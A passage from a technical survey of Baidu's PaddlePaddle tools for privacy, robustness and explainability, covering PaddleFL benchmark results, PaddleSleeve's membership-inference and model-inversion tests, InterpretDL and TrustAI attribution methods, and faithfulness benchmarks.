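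Secret sharing hides the updates that plain federated learning exposes, but it doesn't limit what recipients can learn about the training data from the finished model. A hospital could train a model entirely on secret shares, and the published model could still leak its patients' records. Of PaddleFL's options, only DP-SGD addresses this kind of leak.

### Accuracy, speed and use

*UniFed* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) is the best independent test of PaddleFL. It compared 11 open-source frameworks for federated learning. Liu, Shi and colleagues trained the same types of model with federated averaging on several horizontally divided data sets. The table gives accuracy for the handwriting task and AUC for the other two. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

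| Task | Model | PaddleFL | Other frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 2 sites | Three-layer network | 82.7% | 83.0% to 83.5% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, 2 sites | Three-layer network | 98.2% | 98.6% to 98.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 178 sites | Three-layer network | 59.4% | 58.9% to 75.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 178 sites | LeNet, a small image network | 77.0% | 63.3% to 83.4% |

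With two sites, PaddleFL came last by less than a percentage point, which would rarely matter in practice. The gap was larger on the handwriting task, but PaddleFL still did better than two of the six other frameworks with LeNet, so Liu and colleagues' description of its results there as consistently lower isn't quite right. They attribute the lower results to PaddlePaddle but did not test this.

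They couldn't test PFM because the official example for secure multi-party computation failed to run in version 1.2.0, even though they followed the instructions. Split learning, another method for vertically divided data, didn't work either, because part of its installation code was disabled. PaddleFL's developers had planned split learning and a GPU version of PFM for late 2021, but only the GPU version arrived in working order, and it excluded PrivC.

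As a result, there is little evidence of how fast PFM is. PaddleFL's *Instructions for Federated Learning with MPC* has a sample program that trains a linear model of house prices on 13 features and prints the time taken, but the page doesn't give a result. Liu and colleagues' test of CrypTen, another secure computation library, gives a rough idea of the time and data traffic involved. One party had 13 features of credit card customers and their repayment outcomes, and the other had 10 more features. Training a three-layer network with CrypTen took 688 seconds and sent 66 gigabytes between the parties. Two federated systems that used decision trees sent about 1.4 gigabytes each, and the faster one finished in 456 seconds with a better model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cryptography from that of using a network instead of trees, but the difference in traffic is very large.

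Baidu used PaddleFL in its Data Federation Platform, a service for training models jointly with hospitals, financial firms, researchers and government bodies. DataFunTalk's *Baidu Data Federation Platform*, a summary of a Baidu researcher's talk, describes two ways to connect. Organisations with their own servers link them securely to Baidu's, while those without servers upload their data to Baidu's cloud, which creates a temporary cluster for the job. With the second method, data no longer stays with its owner, which is the main attraction of federated learning, and its protection depends on the security of Baidu's cloud.

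The platform used PaddleFL for horizontally divided data and balanced the work between fast and slow machines. The speaker reported shorter training times with no loss of accuracy, but the summary gives no numbers for either. For vertically divided data, the platform used a separate method, Secure-GBM, which exchanges encrypted gradients. The summary's figures of an 82% cut in dispatch time and savings of 47% to 70% concern a project on scheduling shared vehicles with map data, not PaddleFL.

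PaddleFL also became part of PaddleDTX, another PaddlePaddle project, which combines decentralised file storage with federated learning. PaddleDTX's first public version, in January 2022, could train only linear and logistic regression, according to the project's *Change Log* (2022). Version 2.0.0, released that June, added the neural networks that PaddleFL provides.

Outside reviewers found the library hard to use. *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), which introduced the competing Sherpa.ai framework, described PaddleFL's documentation as sparse and said DP-SGD was its only differential privacy algorithm. *Federated Learning for Healthcare Domain* (2022) described PaddleFL as still at an early stage, with too few examples. Liu and colleagues judged the tutorial and sample code more favorably, but found no reference documentation for the programming interface and no built-in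 tests.

PaddleFL's last listed release, version 1.2.0, dates from December 2021. The installation instructions require PaddlePaddle 1.8.5, and the sample programs use that generation's programming interface. PaddlePaddle has since passed version 3.0, so a team using PaddleFL today has to either keep an old copy of the framework or port the code. Researchers can also choose other frameworks. *Performance Benchmarking of Federated Learning Frameworks for Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports results for Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and FedBioMed, and the overall comparison in *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) covers Flower, FedML, Substra and OpenFL.

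### PaddleSleeve's tests and defences

PaddleSleeve tests finished models, including for the leaks that PFM can't prevent. PaddlePaddle's security document lists four kinds of test. Two test robustness, one by generating adversarial examples and the other by imitating natural disturbances, much as Perceptron does with blur and bad weather. The other two, membership inference and model inversion, test privacy.

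Membership inference works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) turned this into an attack that needs only a model's outputs. The attacker trains imitation models on their own data, so they know which records each one was trained on. They then train another model to distinguish outputs for training records from outputs for other records, and apply it to the target model's outputs.

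A developer can run a simpler test, because they already know which records were in the training set. Suppose a model is more than 95% confident about 600 of 1,000 training records, but only 200 of 1,000 new ones. Guessing "member" when confidence exceeds 95% and "non-member" otherwise is then right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That figure can overstate or understate the danger. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training set, the same rule would flag 60 of them and 1,980 others, so a flagged person would have only about a 3% chance of having been in the set. But because the figure is an average, it can understate the danger for a few unusual records that an attacker could identify almost every time.

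A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is private, since a better attack may succeed. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, by Xue, Sun and colleagues, for example, describes an attack that infers membership from the process of generating adversarial examples, rather than from the model's confidence alone. Differential privacy limits all such attacks. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 20% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 22% of members.

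In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face recognition model's gradients can start from a blank image and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the model's score for one person. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021) describes a version for attackers without gradient access, who first build a substitute model that closely imitates the target. The result is often a typical example of a class rather than a training image. The attack is most harmful when a class consists of one person, because the typical example is then that person's face.

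PaddleSleeve's defences include input denoising and adversarial training, as AdvBox's do. They also include a "privacy enhancement optimizer", which replaces the usual procedure for updating weights. It is probably a form of DP-SGD, but PaddlePaddle's document gives no algorithm or settings and does not specify which attacks the tests use.

The same document warns that a malicious model file could take over a computer when it is loaded, a danger that none of these tests covers. PaddlePaddle's function for loading models uses pickle, a Python file format that can run code as a file opens, so the attack could happen before anyone had tested the model. PaddlePaddle advises developers to inspect untrusted models and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

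The security document has no reference to AdvBox, so it is unclear whether PaddleSleeve reuses AdvBox's code. Web searches found no published evaluation of PaddleSleeve, so it is also unclear how well its attacks find leaks or how much its defences reduce accuracy. Developers updated the library for longer than AdvBox or PaddleFL. Its PaddlePaddle repository had a push on 12 June 2024, but only 77 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, that November.

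## InterpretDL and Baidu's use of the term "trustworthy AI", 2021 to 2026

### One interface for many methods

InterpretDL is a library of methods for explaining what PaddlePaddle models do. Li and colleagues counted 16 methods in their 2022 journal paper and listed 19 in a later project introduction. All the methods share one interface, in which a user loads a model into an "interpreter" and calls `interpret` on an input. This takes two lines of code and no changes to the model. The developers kept the framework-specific code in one module, so many of the methods also work on models from other frameworks. Automated tests cover 93% of the library's code.

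Li and colleagues say that two similar libraries, Captum for PyTorch and tf-explain for TensorFlow, explain only a trained model's individual predictions, while InterpretDL also has methods for examining the training process and the training data.

### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME approximates a network near one input with a simple linear model. For an image, it groups neighbouring pixels into patches, hides random sets of patches and records the network's score each time. It then fits the linear model to those scores, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient in the linear model is its importance.

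The same method works on words. Suppose a network gives a restaurant review a 70% chance of being positive. Hiding the word "slow" raises this to 90%, hiding "great" lowers it to 20%, and hiding both gives 50%. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "great" a score of +0.45 and "slow" a score of −0.25. The effect of "slow" is −0.2 when "great" is present and −0.3 when it is hidden, and LIME's score is the average of the two.

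Like a black-box attack, LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. In PaddlePaddle's introductory tutorial for InterpretDL, LIME runs the model 3,000 times to explain one image, which takes about 20 seconds.

Grad-CAM looks inside the network instead. It works on convolutional networks, whose later layers produce a stack of small maps that each show where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map Aₖ and averages it over the map to get a weight αₖ. It then combines the maps:

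heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the areas that raise the score. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last maps measure 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel block, so the heat map is coarse.

### Integrated Gradients

An ordinary gradient describes the effect of tiny changes at one point, which can be a poor guide to how much an input contributed overall. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

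IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For example, let f = x₁ · x₂, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The points on the line are (2t, 3t), where t runs from 0 to 1.

- The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 3t, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by the change in x₁ gives 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The gradient for x₂ is x₁, or 2t, which averages 1. Multiplying by the change in x₂ gives 3 × 1 = 3.

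The two scores add up to 6, the model's output. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Multiplying each input by its gradient at (2, 3) would instead give 6 and 6, which add up to twice the model's output.

Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use. With a baseline of (1, 1), the scores for the same model and input become 2 and 3, which add up to 6 − 1 = 5, and the two inputs now look unequally important. A black baseline causes a similar problem for images, because black pixels match it and so always score zero, even if they belong to a black cat that the model has recognised.

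### Forgetting events

The three methods above explain one prediction at a time, while counting forgetting events helps a developer examine the training set. On each pass through the training set, the software checks whether the model classifies each example correctly. A forgetting event occurs when the model gets an example wrong after getting it right on the previous check. If the results for one photograph over six passes are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, the photograph has two forgetting events.

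Examples that a model often forgets tend to be unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. A developer can use the count to decide which examples to look at first, but not to determine which of the three problems an example has. The method has to run during training, so it can't explain a model that someone else has already trained. In late 2022, Li and colleagues added a method that learns to recognise mislabelled examples from such training records.

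### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

PaddlePaddle's tutorial explains ResNet-50's predictions for a photograph of a dog and a cat. The model gives "bull mastiff" a probability of 32% and "tiger cat" 11%. For "tiger cat", LIME highlights the cat, but SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, highlights both animals. The developers attribute this to how the software draws the SmoothGrad picture, which merges the three colour channels and may hide some information. LIME's picture looks better, but it may not describe the model more accurately.

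A more serious problem is that some methods produce convincing heat maps whatever the model has learned. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Julius Adebayo's group replaced the weights in a network's top layers with random numbers. Several methods still highlighted the important parts of the image, so their heat maps could not have depended on what those layers had learned.

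InterpretDL's developers accept the objection. In the tutorial, they write that explanations independent of the model are wrong "no matter how well the explanations are aligned with human's expectations". The library therefore includes tests of faithfulness, which the developers call "trustworthiness".

The main test hides parts of the image in order of importance. If the explanation is faithful, hiding the highest-scoring patches first should lower the model's probability quickly, and hiding the lowest-scoring ones first should lower it slowly. Here is an example with invented numbers:

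| Patches hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest-scoring first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The average gap between the rows is (0 + 0.35 + 0.50 + 0) / 4, or about 0.21. A random ranking would give an average gap close to zero.

The test can't fully separate the loss of useful information from the strangeness of an image with holes in it. Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a benchmark that they built on InterpretDL and published in 2023, reported results for ResNet-50 that show how large this problem is:

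| Ranking of pixels | Average fall in probability, highest-scoring first | Average gap between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 |

Hiding pixels at random did almost as much damage as hiding the ones that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The gap between the two orders is more informative than the fall alone because it subtracts the damage that both cause. The two measures rank the three methods differently, and Grad-CAM has the smallest fall but the largest gap.

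Sara Hooker's group proposed retraining the model on images with the supposedly important pixels removed, so that it would be familiar with the gaps. In the survey, Li and colleagues reply that retraining takes a lot of computation and explains how a type of model learns rather than what one trained model does. The second objection is fair, since a retrained model may rely on different clues, but without retraining, the model is still tested on images unlike those it was trained on.

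The hiding test can also give a correct explanation a low score. If a model can recognise a dog from either its face or its body, hiding the face may not change the model's prediction, even though the model used the face. Li, Du and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours LIME, which also works by hiding parts of the input.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They painted patches on some training images and reversed those images' labels, so a model could learn the labels only by using the patches. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all scored at least 0.998 out of 1 at finding the patches, compared with 0.078 for random pixels. The methods can therefore find what a model relies on, at least when it is as simple as a painted patch, but the test was too easy to show which method is best.

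No method was consistently the most faithful across nine image models and five language models. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six types of image model and likewise found that changing the test settings can change the methods' ranking. The software can also have faults. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests that uses models with known behaviour, revealed a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements a method.

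InterpretDL's classification of its tests has also changed. The journal paper lists localisation, which checks whether a heat map falls on the labelled object, as a test of trustworthiness, but the later project introduction lists it under "interpretability". The later label is more accurate, because a model may rely on the background, in which case a faithful heat map would miss the object.

### TrustAI

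Baidu's *TrustAI* (2022) applies similar methods to language models and draws on InterpretDL's code. It can score the words in a text or find the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Other functions use such results to improve a model, for example by finding badly labelled data, choosing new examples to label or removing irrelevant text before the model answers a question.

An example from the project shows how hard explanations can be to judge. TrustAI applies Integrated Gradients to a sentiment model processing a Chinese sentence that means "this hotel is rather dated". A person would have chosen "dated" as the most important word, but its two characters score only 0.044 and 0.048. The highest scores go to a marker that ends the sentence (0.131) and the first character of "this" (0.127). The model may really have relied on the marker, or Integrated Gradients may have overestimated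 its influence, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### The 2022 benchmark

Wang, Shen and eight other Baidu researchers built a set of about 12,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese to compare such explanations systematically (*A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, 2022). The benchmark covers three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Language students marked the words that justified each correct answer, and senior annotators checked their choices.

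The researchers measured plausibility by how well a method's top-scoring words matched the words people had marked. For faithfulness, they made small edits to each text, such as changing "what are some reasons to travel alone" to "list some reasons to travel alone", and checked whether the ranking of words stayed similar. At each position i, they computed the share of the edited text's top i words that were also in the original's top i, and averaged these shares. If the original ranking is "travel, alone, reasons" and the new one is "alone, travel, reasons", the shares are 0, 1 and 1, which average to 67%.

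They tested three models: an LSTM, which is an older and smaller type of network, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The three attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME and attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word. These are the results for the larger RoBERTa, with plausibility first and consistency second, both out of 100:

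| Task | Integrated Gradients | Attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 35.0 / 40.6 | 23.3 / 75.9 | 41.4 / 62.9 |
| Sentiment, Chinese | 37.9 / 43.6 | 30.7 / 67.9 | 39.0 / 53.0 |
| Similarity, English | 52.7 / 49.7 | 56.8 / 75.4 | 61.2 / 71.8 |
| Similarity, Chinese | 71.8 / 58.1 | 68.0 / 67.0 | 76.8 / 74.3 |
| Reading, English | 18.0 / 18.0 | 26.6 / 76.0 | not tested |
| Reading, Chinese | 25.2 / 61.9 | 28.5 / 48.8 | not tested |

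LIME's explanations were closest to people's judgments on both tasks where the researchers used it. Attention was the most consistent method in four of the six rows, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally more faithful than Integrated Gradients.

That conclusion is doubtful because consistency isn't the same as faithfulness. A method that ranked words alphabetically would be very consistent but have nothing to do with the model. Wang and colleagues' own deletion test on English sentiment suggests the opposite conclusion. Removing the words that attention ranked highest lowered the larger RoBERTa's probability for its answer by only 0.095, compared with 0.260 for Integrated Gradients and 0.505 for LIME. They suspect that the deletion test is inaccurate for attention, but the results fit equally well with attention being consistent but unfaithful.

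The Chinese sentiment results have another weakness. The larger RoBERTa had 95.0% accuracy on its usual test data but only 62.6% on the benchmark, where random guessing would get about half right. People marked the words that supported the correct answer, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer could score badly on plausibility.

A second benchmark, *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, followed in July 2022. It tests how well language models fill in missing words, again in English and Chinese, and covers areas such as grammar, knowledge and reasoning.

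### Security, safety and trustworthiness

Baidu introduced AdvBox in English as a set of "AI model security tools". "Security" is narrower than the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. The translator notes this in the English edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* by TC 260, China's national committee on information security standards. The translation uses "security" wherever the meaning is debatable.

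Baidu was one of the white paper's 29 institutional authors. According to an appendix on company practice, adversarial examples have "hampered the trustworthy and healthy development of AI", and AdvBox is Baidu's "overall solution" to them. Baidu's security work was therefore described in terms of trust before InterpretDL existed. The appendix also lists formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a model resists certain changes, as a feature of AdvBox, but none of the six attacks and six defences in the 2020 research paper on AdvBox provides such a proof.

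Baidu's researchers used the term more narrowly. Xuhong Li's 2021 talk at ICML had "trustworthiness" in its title. In the survey behind the talk, Li and colleagues define trustworthiness as a property of explanation methods and treat privacy and fairness as separate requirements for models. By their definition, a trustworthy explanation could reveal that a model is unsafe.

Baidu uses the term much more broadly on TrustAI's project page. It describes the toolkit as a "trustworthy AI" toolset (可信AI工具集) and includes functions that mainly improve accuracy. In the same sentence, Baidu says the toolkit helps bring models into use safely (*anquan*) and reliably.

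PaddlePaddle's security statement, from version 2.5.2 of the framework, promotes PaddleSleeve under "model security and privacy" rather than trustworthiness, and does not mention InterpretDL or TrustAI. None of these documents presents AdvBox, PaddleFL, PaddleSleeve and InterpretDL as parts of a single trustworthy AI programme.

Robustness and explanation are nevertheless technically connected. Li and colleagues' survey cites research that found adversarially trained image models rely more on shape and less on texture, and have pixel gradients that are easier for people to interpret. Adversarial training, AdvBox's main defence, could therefore also make InterpretDL's gradient-based explanations easier to read.

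### Upkeep and use on current language models

Baidu first released TrustAI on 20 May 2022, and the last announcement on the project page is dated 29 August that year. On that day, Baidu reported that the text classification system in PaddleNLP, its language-processing library, now included TrustAI's functions. It also opened a contest, which ran until the end of December, on explaining reading comprehension with ERNIE, its family of language models.

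InterpretDL stayed active for longer. As of about spring 2025, the latest news in its project introduction was from June 2024, when a conference accepted a paper by Li and colleagues on attribution for large language models. The code for that method is in a separate repository. Like the 2022 paper, the introduction still listed influence functions as planned work. These functions estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example were left out of training.

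The new method addresses a gap, because most of InterpretDL's methods explain a single number, such as the score for "positive", whereas a chatbot's answer is a long series of word choices that each depend on the earlier ones. The documented tests on ERNIE involve older and simpler uses. InterpretDL's examples include sentiment classifiers that use ERNIE 1.0 and 2.0, and the M4 benchmark includes tests of ERNIE 2.0 on film reviews.

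PaddlePaddle's introduction to version 3.2 emphasises training large models, scientific computing and support for different chips. It does not mention TrustAI or any of the four main tools. Such a short overview would leave out many working projects, so the omission is only weak evidence that Baidu has stopped using them.
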